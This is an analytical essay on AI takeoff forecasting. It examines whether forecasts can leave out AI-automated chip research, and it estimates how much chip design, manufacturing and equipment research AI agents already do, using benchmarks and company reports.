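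The group's AI Futures Model of December 2025 is more detailed. In it, software research depends on both researchers and experiments, and the compute for experiments follows a fixed projection. The model has no equations for automated chip research, chip production or the wider economy, and one of its developers adjusted the results by judgment, partly to make up for this. The adjustment raised the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The developer therefore expected the omission of chips to matter more after the first year.

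In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's findings to update the group's forecast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They kept the existing model, selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, and added several simpler extrapolations. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially.

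The projection of computing growth still does not respond to AI progress, as ronbodkin explains in *AI Takeoff* (2026). The post presents a variant of the model in which computation grows by about 180% a year. ronbodkin considers a fixed projection reasonable over about two years unless markets crash, and other assumptions matter more over that period. If AI gets better at judging the real value of research as quickly as the AI Futures Model assumes, the variant predicts that AI will start to beat top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If this ability improves more slowly, the predicted date is February 2029.

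METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also takes computing growth as given.

| Forecast | Growth in computation | AI-driven chip research |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | None | Left out |
| AI Futures Model | Fixed projection | Left out, with an adjustment by judgment |
| ronbodkin's variant | 2.8-fold a year | Left out |
| METR's simpler model | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing | Left out |
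| Full Takeoff Model | Depends on spending and hardware quality | Included |
| *GATE* | Depends on spending and hardware quality | Only through money for research |

A fixed projection includes the chip progress that comes from research people already do, and leaves out only the extra progress that AI might bring. For example, if computation grows 2.6-fold a year and chips get 26% better, spending must be roughly doubling. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* supports such projections for the next few years, concluding that current trends in investment, hardware and energy can feasibly continue until 2030. It lists large-scale automation of research among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend.

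### Software research runs on chips

Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit for recent progress, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These statements are compatible because finding better algorithms takes compute. Training models for customers uses only part of a developer's compute. Researchers use much of the rest to test ideas, and they may run many failed experiments before they find a better algorithm.

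METR's simpler model includes this input directly:

growth rate of S ∝ L^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour after allowing for the tasks AI has taken over, and C is computation. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure how strongly research responds to labour and to computation. METR sets ζ at 65% to 88% of the sum of the two. At the middle of METR's ranges, ζ is about 0.7, so computation that grows 2.6-fold a year nearly doubles the pace of software research each year, if nothing else changes. If computation grew only through better chips, at 26% a year, the pace would rise by about 17% a year. In METR's typical simulation, growth in computation contributes more to research output than growth in labour, even though AI is taking over most of the work.

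Computation may also explain some of the acceleration that METR credited to AI. Its confidence that training compute was not responsible does not settle the matter, because developers can increase research compute without training bigger models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a developer whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments. He uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

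software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling research compute alone by 37%. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast. Once Tadepalli allows for the likely growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

A proposal to slow AI down gives another indication of how much research compute matters. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that developers limit the share of their computation that goes into making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a developer without a cap uses 64% of its computation this way, so the cap would cut that amount to roughly a quarter.

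The same example shows why improving chips is a slow way to supply more computation. At their recent pace, chips would take six years to become four times as good. A developer can buy additional chips or move existing ones from other uses much sooner. But if it already devotes 64% of its computation to this research, moving chips can increase that amount by at most 56%, even if it stops serving customers.

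### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Suppose the number of chips is fixed and AI supplies a hundred times as much research labour. The additional AI researchers could choose better experiments and design them more carefully. Software progress could keep accelerating without chip research if this made up for the shortage of computation, but not if every useful idea still needed a large test.

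The constant-elasticity function from the Full Takeoff Model can represent both possibilities. Its two equally weighted inputs are now the computation available for experiments and all research labour, human and artificial. If the elasticity of substitution θ is above 1, labour can replace experiments, and software progress accelerates when the returns to research are high enough. If θ is below 1, fixed computation caps research input. Software progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. In that case, a fixed human staff could also keep it accelerating.

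The available estimates of θ come from how AI developers responded to prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, and θ is the percentage by which developers increased computation per researcher for each 1% fall in that relative price. Data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek give a θ of about 2.6, so labour looks like a good substitute for computation.

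The result reverses if one counts experiments instead of FLOP. Researchers may need to test ideas at nearly the scale of their largest models, which grew very quickly. The number of experiments they can run at that scale is research compute divided by the compute in the largest training run. On this measure, experiments became more expensive while pay changed little, yet developers spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimate of θ is −0.1, which is impossible in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error.

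The next table uses these values and two others in the function, with both inputs starting at 1. It treats −0.1 as zero. In the last column, developers use the extra computation only for experiments.

| θ | Basis | Research input with 100 times the labour | With 10 times the computation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Developers' choices, counting all research compute | 35 times | 46 times |
| 1 | Form of METR's and Greenblatt's equations | 10 times | 32 times |
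| 0.87 | AI Futures Model's central value | 7 times | 29 times |
| 0 | Developers' choices, counting near-frontier experiments | No increase | 10 times |

If θ is 2.6, ten times as much computation adds only about 30% to research input, so a forecast can ignore better chips for some time. Research input rises only as fast as the supply of experiments if θ is zero. At 0.87, fixed computation limits research input, but with equal weights the limit is about 100 times today's level. METR argues that using 0.87 instead of 1 hardly changes its forecast, because the ratio of labour to computation changes only 10- to 100-fold over the forecast period.

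Neither estimate from developers' choices deserves much confidence. Both rest on four firms and a lot of guesswork about pay and research compute. For lack of better data, the calculation assumes that every firm's research compute was the same multiple of its training compute in every year. This in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of how firms varied that number. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but developers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and more research could improve the extrapolation.

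Kaplan's figures make the pessimistic estimate somewhat less worrying. If a developer's largest training runs stay near 10^26 FLOP while its research compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the number of experiments it can run at that scale also grows 2.6-fold a year. The bottleneck would return if the developer started training much larger models, which Anthropic or its competitors may well do.

A separate concern is that some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, so software progress could slow if computation stopped growing, even if researchers could still run plenty of experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against acceleration from software alone, but expects the effect to be small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do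 not grow much in that time, so their growth can explain little of the measured gain.

### What better chips would change

More efficient software makes experiments and the largest training run more efficient by the same factor, so it does not by itself relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments. Better chips can, because with twice the FLOP per dollar, a developer can keep its largest training run at its current size and run twice as many experiments at that scale for the same money. If it doubles the size of the training run instead, it gets a more capable model but no additional experiments.

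Suppose AI researchers are so plentiful that only experiments limit software progress. Research input then rises in proportion to research compute. In the idea production function, the growth rate of software eventually settles at r times the growth rate of research input. If r for software is about 1 and spending on chips stays flat, software would eventually improve only as fast as chips, at 26% a year instead of its recent sixfold a year.

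Faster chip improvement would then raise effective compute both directly and by speeding up software progress. If AI doubled the pace of chip improvement, from 26% to 59% a year, software would eventually improve by 59% a year as well. Effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold. That is still much slower than today's progress, which depends on rapidly growing budgets as well as better chips.

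If labour can replace experiments, the same improvement in chips matters less. It still lets the developer run more AI researchers, but the software loop can provide them faster.

### Three ways takeoff could unfold

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible. They differ in how far software can go before it needs help from hardware.

In the gradual scenario, AI progress keeps accelerating only if AI and robots also build more chip factories, because software and chip research together are too weak to sustain the acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, held back by delays in building and equipping factories, and eventually becomes so fast that AI capabilities double within months or less. Chip research matters from the beginning in this scenario because the software feedback loop alone would fade. A forecast that leaves out both chip research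 and chip production would wrongly predict a permanent slowdown.

In the bumpy scenario, software progress is rapid at first but fades after about three orders of magnitude. Forethought equates this to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or about three years of progress at the recent rate of tenfold growth in effective compute per year. Further progress then comes mainly from hardware and is slow at first.

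Chip research has almost no effect during the burst, but its timing still matters. If the 1,000-fold gain in efficiency applied to running AI as well as training it, existing chips could support 1,000 times as many AI researchers once the burst was over. Those researchers would still have to wait for laboratories and fabs. A developer or chip firm that started automating chip research early in the burst could shorten the plateau that follows. A software-only forecast might predict the burst well without predicting how long the plateau lasts.

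In the rapid scenario, software improves by at least 6 orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chip research and production, so both hardware loops are running fast before software progress noticeably slows. Chip research is then unnecessary for reaching strongly superhuman AI, though it affects how far progress continues. This scenario depends on AI greatly shortening manufacturing, even though chemistry and equipment impose minimum times.

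Forethought observes that there has been little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy scenarios. Leaving out chip research causes the largest errors in these two scenarios because both allow long delays before AI becomes significantly superhuman.

### How far ahead can a forecast ignore chip research?

A rough calculation shows how the answer changes with time. Suppose that AI takes over chip research and makes chips improve five times as fast, and that the world's stock of computation would otherwise grow 2.6-fold a year. The table shows how much larger this would make the stock, for two delays between the research and the first better chips. A one-year delay is plausible for new designs that existing fabs can make, and a three-year delay for new manufacturing processes. The calculation ignores chips wearing out.

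| Years since AI took over chip research | Gain in computation, one-year delay | Gain in computation, three-year delay | Software improvement at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 6-fold |
| 2 | 1.5-fold | None | 36-fold |
| 3 | 3.3-fold | None | 220-fold |
| 5 | 21-fold | 3.3-fold | 7,800-fold |

If takeoff lasts up to about two years, a forecast can safely leave out automated chip research. Even with the shorter delay, it adds about a tenth as many orders of magnitude as software does. The forecast should still include the growth in computation already under way, which is almost sevenfold in two years. Holding computation fixed, as the AI 2027 takeoff forecast does, is reasonable only if takeoff lasts a few months.

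Over two to five years, a model can safely leave out faster chip progress if software progress can keep accelerating without more computation. That requires both high enough returns to software research and AI labour that can replace experiments, and neither is certain. If software progress slows after three orders of magnitude, better chips could provide much of the progress later in this period. A forecaster who cannot rule that out should at least run the model with and without faster chip progress.

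Beyond five years, chip research belongs in the model unless takeoff has already finished. Spending cannot keep doubling every year, so better chips will account for a growing share of any increase in computation. In METR's projection, growth in computation slows to 25% a year by 2058, which is about what better chips alone provide now. By then, a projection that takes growth in computation as given in effect assumes how much AI speeds up chip research.

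These periods start when AI takes over a large share of chip research. A forecast made several years before then can leave out the chip loop for that much longer.

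## How much chip research can AI do now?

If r for chip research is about 5, the chip loop accelerates once AI does more than a fifth of the research, and automated software research lowers that threshold. No chip firm publishes its own f_H. The available evidence consists of tests of AI agents, company announcements and a few studies of manufacturing, and most of it concerns chip design.

### What would have to be measured

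To measure f_H, a firm would list its research tasks, record what each one costs, and add up the costs of the tasks that AI completes without a person. Small jobs that AI already does well would add little to this total.

Nvidia uses an AI program called NVCell to design standard cells, the small circuits from which engineers assemble a processor. Each time Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told a conference that this used to take eight people about ten months, as PC Gamer reports. NVCell now does it overnight on a single graphics processor. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the program's cells match or beat human designs on area, power and speed.

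AI has taken over that task, but it is a small part of designing a chip. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a leading-edge chip takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. A team of 300 working for two years would put in 7,200 person-months, and the 80 that NVCell saves are about 1% of that. The true share is probably lower, since one cell library can serve several chips. Running NVCell on twice as many processors would also add little, because the job already takes only a night. The feedback loop needs tasks in which more AI labour keeps producing better results.

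Other announcements describe faster tools. Nvidia says it now runs the software it uses to design its next chips on its own Vera processors. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's early result that two common verification programs run 1.5 times as fast on Vera as on a competing AMD system. An engineer who gets results sooner can try more designs but still has to decide which ones to try. Adding more Vera processors would not remove that limit, so this kind of speed-up does not raise f_H.

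### Tests of whole design jobs

Before a firm manufactures a chip, its engineers have to verify that the design meets its specification. Krishna and colleagues note that people often put verification at more than half of design spending. A single manufacturing run can cost tens of millions of dollars, so firms can't afford to find faults afterwards.

*DVBench* (Qian, Li et al., 2026) tests whether AI agents can do a complete verification job. Each of the 95 tasks gives an agent a specification and a simulator, but not the circuit's source code. The agent must plan the tests and write a program that runs them. To succeed, that program must accept the correct circuit, catch all ten faulty versions, exercise at least 90% of the design on each of four measures, and contain a model that predicts the circuit's outputs exactly.

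The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in the company's Codex software, succeeded on 20 of the 95 tasks (21%), taking about 16 minutes per task. Its programs compiled every time, accepted the correct circuit in 90 tasks, and caught 86% of the faults on average. But they caught all ten faults in only 56% of tasks. Qian and colleagues examined 50 failures from an earlier round and attributed 70% of them to tests that did not cover the right situations. In one task, the agent held an input steady for so long that a circuit reading it a cycle late gave the same answer as a correct one.

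An 86% catch rate could save an engineer a lot of work, but the engineer would still be needed. If someone has to review every result and failed attempts are worth nothing, then at a 21% success rate the agent saves time only if a review takes less than 21% as long as doing the job. In practice, failed attempts usually produce something useful, so the agent could help well before it could work alone.

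In layout, too, AI can help but can't take over the work. The Nova-Silicon Team's *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026) gave agents a real industrial design with 99 large blocks, which fill 71% of an L-shaped area. The agents had to position the blocks so that the remaining circuits and wires would fit and signals would arrive on time. Standard design software then completed each layout far enough to estimate its quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

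| Source of the layout | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layout by an engineer | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Nova-SI, the team's own specialised system | 58.0 | 81.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose agent | 31.2 | 64.8 |

This comparison covers one chip, and nobody recorded how long the engineer took. GPT-6 Astra had only four attempts, whereas a firm that could afford hundreds would keep the best one. Still, none of the 40 attempts across all systems reached the engineer's score.

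*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild 18 circuits that they could operate but not inspect. The agents reproduced the behaviour completely in 12% of trials when they knew nothing about the circuit's purpose, and in 15% when they had a short description. These averages understate what the best agents can do, because four of the six tested did very badly. Of the 58 rebuilt circuits that worked, only three beat the original on power, area and delay combined, and the median circuit used 52% more power. The originals were hard to beat because experts had already optimised them with help from AI.

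Nvidia and ChipAgents, a startup that sells AI agents for chip design, have also released a benchmark. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

Agents do far better on narrow questions. *Back to the Future* (2026) presents a system that used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro model and correctly answered 95% of 150 queries about simulation records. By January 2025, ChipAgents had solved 152 of the 156 problems in an Nvidia test of writing short descriptions of circuits, according to I-Connect007. High scores on such tests don't mean that AI could do nearly all of chip design, because real projects are much larger and early mistakes carry through. In *DVBench*, agents that wrote poor test plans also tended to fail the whole job.

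### From a short brief to a finished layout

Some agents have carried a design through every stage. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) describes an agent that took about 80 hours to design an accelerator for running language models. The agent started from a roughly one-page brief and a research paper on compressing a language model's working memory. It chose the architecture, wrote and tested the circuits, and fitted them to a reprogrammable chip. Krishna, Krishna and Chin work at Verkor, the startup that builds the agent.

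The first version of the agent, described in March, took 12 hours to design a simple processor from a 219-word brief. In simulation, the processor was about as fast as a low-end Intel Celeron from 2011. Verkor estimates that the second version, tested about five months after the first, can handle tasks 80 times as large. At that pace, any estimate of f_H will soon be out of date.

Neither design is evidence that AI can do a fifth of the work at a firm like Nvidia. The processor was far simpler than a commercial one, and its layout followed manufacturing rules made for academic research. Verkor tested the accelerator on short inputs because it had too few simulation servers for longer ones. Krishna and colleagues also found that human review was the main bottleneck. In March they had argued that experienced architects would still need to guide the agent, although they expected such systems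 to cut the design time for the most complex chips to between three and six months.

### What chip companies report

OpenAI used its own models to help develop Jalapeño, a commercial processor for running AI models. In nine months, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took the processor from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the manufacturer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that how much the models shortened the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits.

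The nine months exclude some of the preparation. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), writing in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. That is still fast, but Broadcom's experience and a single-purpose design would also have saved time. Tom's Hardware points out that it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. Without a comparable project that didn't use AI, we can't tell from the schedule how much of the work AI did.

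In June 2026 the design-software company Cadence announced what it called the first fully autonomous AI design engineer. Nvidia's engineers will each use such agents to run hundreds of simulations, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*. Stock Titan's *Cadence and NVIDIA Unveil Fully Autonomous AI Design Engineer for Chip Development* reports that Cadence expects this to cut some checks from five weeks to less than a day. These were the vendor's figures for a product that had not yet reached early access. Each engineer would still direct the agents, so "autonomous" describes the individual checks better than the whole job.

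Nvidia uses AI at many stages of chip design, but Dally says it is still "a long way" from AI that designs a processor without people, according to *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* (Tom's Hardware). In July 2026, Nvidia's head of computational engineering told reporters that AI helps engineers explore far more alternatives. Investors are betting that AI will do more than this. ChipAgents, which develops AI agents for chip design, has raised about $134 million, most of it in 2026, according to *Nvidia partner ChipAgents raises $60M for agentic chip design* (The Next Web).

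### Google's AlphaEvolve and AlphaChip

Google has used AI to help design its own AI processors, called TPUs, for longer than most firms. In 2025 it reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it. The AlphaEvolve paper adds that ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage of the design process. The result shows that an AI agent can improve a heavily optimised circuit description, but the change may not have improved the finished chip.

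AlphaEvolve also sped up one TPU program by 23%, which cut training time for Google's Gemini models by 1%. In takeoff models, finding such speedups counts as software research because it gets more computing done on existing chips.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes AlphaChip, an older system that positions large blocks, mostly memory, within a section of a chip. This is the same kind of task as in the Nova-Silicon test. AlphaChip trained on earlier layouts, with rewards for short wires and low congestion. According to the paper, it then produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than those of Google's engineers.

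Google says it has used AlphaChip to help design several generations of TPU and other chips. It reports that AlphaChip laid out 10 sections of the TPU v5e and 25 of the later Trillium, where the wires were about 6% shorter than in the engineers' layouts.

Other researchers disputed whether the method beat existing ones. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts that Google had not published and tested the system on public designs. A commercial tool generally produced better layouts, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and keeps mostly those that help. The team also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper had not mentioned.

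In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean objected that the San Diego group had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier layouts, had used far less computation and had stopped training too soon. They added that leaving out the starting positions did not make AlphaChip's layouts worse. *Nature* investigated the AlphaChip paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

The San Diego tests are a poor guide to AlphaChip at its best, because practice was central to the method. But Google's comparisons use private designs that outsiders can't check. Repeated use in TPUs is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are fit for production, but much weaker evidence that they beat layouts from the best commercial software. AlphaChip's creators have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs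 $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026).

The dispute matters little for f_H because block placement is only one step in designing a chip, and commercial software already did much of that step. Replacing one automatic method with a better one takes little work away from engineers.

### Better circuits and FLOP per dollar

In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Goldie recalls that the TPU team was sceptical of AlphaChip at first. She and Mirhoseini had started by optimising an estimate of wire length, because academic papers reported that measure. Shorter wires can save energy and help signals arrive on time, but a 6% reduction in wire length doesn't give 6% more FLOP per dollar.

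The same is true of arithmetic circuits. Dally reports that PrefixRL, another Nvidia system, designs circuits that are 20% to 30% better than human designs. If these circuits cover a tenth of a processor and become 25% smaller, they free 2.5% of the chip. That would allow about 2.6% more FLOP per dollar, provided manufacturing costs set the price and the designer can fill the space with useful circuits. At the recent pace of improvement, a gain of that size takes about six weeks.

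### Manufacturing processes, equipment and design software

Most of the public evidence on manufacturing concerns faster calculation. The Chinese news site 快科技 reports in *英伟达推出自主AI工程师* (2026) that Samsung has used Nvidia's software to make the calculations for printing circuits 20 times as fast, and that Samsung and TSMC have made some quantum chemistry calculations 50 times as fast. These calculations help engineers predict how light and materials will behave, but the engineers still choose the materials, process the silicon and work out what went wrong.

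An older experiment comes closer to measuring automation. In a 2023 *Nature* study, Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research gave engineers and algorithms the same simulated problem, etching a deep, narrow hole to a precise shape. The engineers made faster progress at first, but the algorithms made the final adjustments much more cheaply. Switching from an expert to an algorithm partway through halved the cost of reaching the target. But the study simulated only one step, whereas a modern process has hundreds of steps on real wafers. The algorithms also lacked the knowledge of physics that current AI systems have, so the result may be weak evidence about those systems.

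There is even less evidence on equipment research. ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025 and planned to use AI in its research, but it has not published how much of that research AI does. Chen and colleagues see AI-driven design tools as still needing to become a core part of hardware work over the coming decade.

Developing chip design software should be easier to automate, because it is mostly programming. Cadence and its main competitor, Synopsys, sell AI agents to chip designers, but those sales don't show how much of the two companies' own research the agents do.

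### An illustrative estimate

The next table combines these stages into a rough value of f_H. It weights each stage by the research spending of leading firms, taken from their annual reports for 2024. The automation shares are guesses informed by the evidence above, so the result is only illustrative.

| Stage | Firms counted | Research spending | Weight | Low share done by AI | High share done by AI |
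|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | $19.4 billion | 52% | 2% | 20% |
| Manufacturing processes | TSMC | $6.4 billion | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| Equipment | ASML, Applied Materials | $7.9 billion | 21% | 0% | 5% |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | $3.6 billion | 10% | 5% | 30% |

For chip design, the low figure includes NVCell and a few other tasks of similar size. The high figure assumes that agents do about the same share of all design work as they did in *DVBench*, and that reviewing their work takes no time. Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives an f_H of about 1.5% in the low case and 15% in the high case.

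Both are below the 20% threshold. The high case would just pass it if r were about 7, but would be only halfway to it if r were 3.3.

The high case matters more when software research is included. If r is 5, AI could make up the shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for the software loop by doing about 8% of chip research. The high case, an f_H of 15%, would be more than enough, while the low case of 1.5% would leave most of the shortfall. Whether AI could make up the shortfall therefore depends on how much chip engineers rely on AI today, which is uncertain. I think the true value is nearer the low case, because the high case counts work that a person still has to check.

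The weights are uncertain too. Nvidia's research budget also pays for software and AI models, but counting only half of it would lower the high estimate by just one percentage point. The weights leave out Intel and Samsung because both companies design and manufacture chips, which makes their budgets hard to divide by stage. Spending may also be a poor guide to what each stage contributes. If the right weights were 65% for manufacturing processes and equipment together and only 25% for chip design, f_H would be between 1% and 11%.

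With the original weights, AI could reach the 20% threshold by doing about a third of chip design and 30% of the work on design software, without doing any research on processes or equipment. If r is only 2, it would have to do about 90% of chip design. These figures assume that better designs can make up for manufacturing processes that improve no faster than before. That assumption becomes harder to believe as AI does more of the design work.
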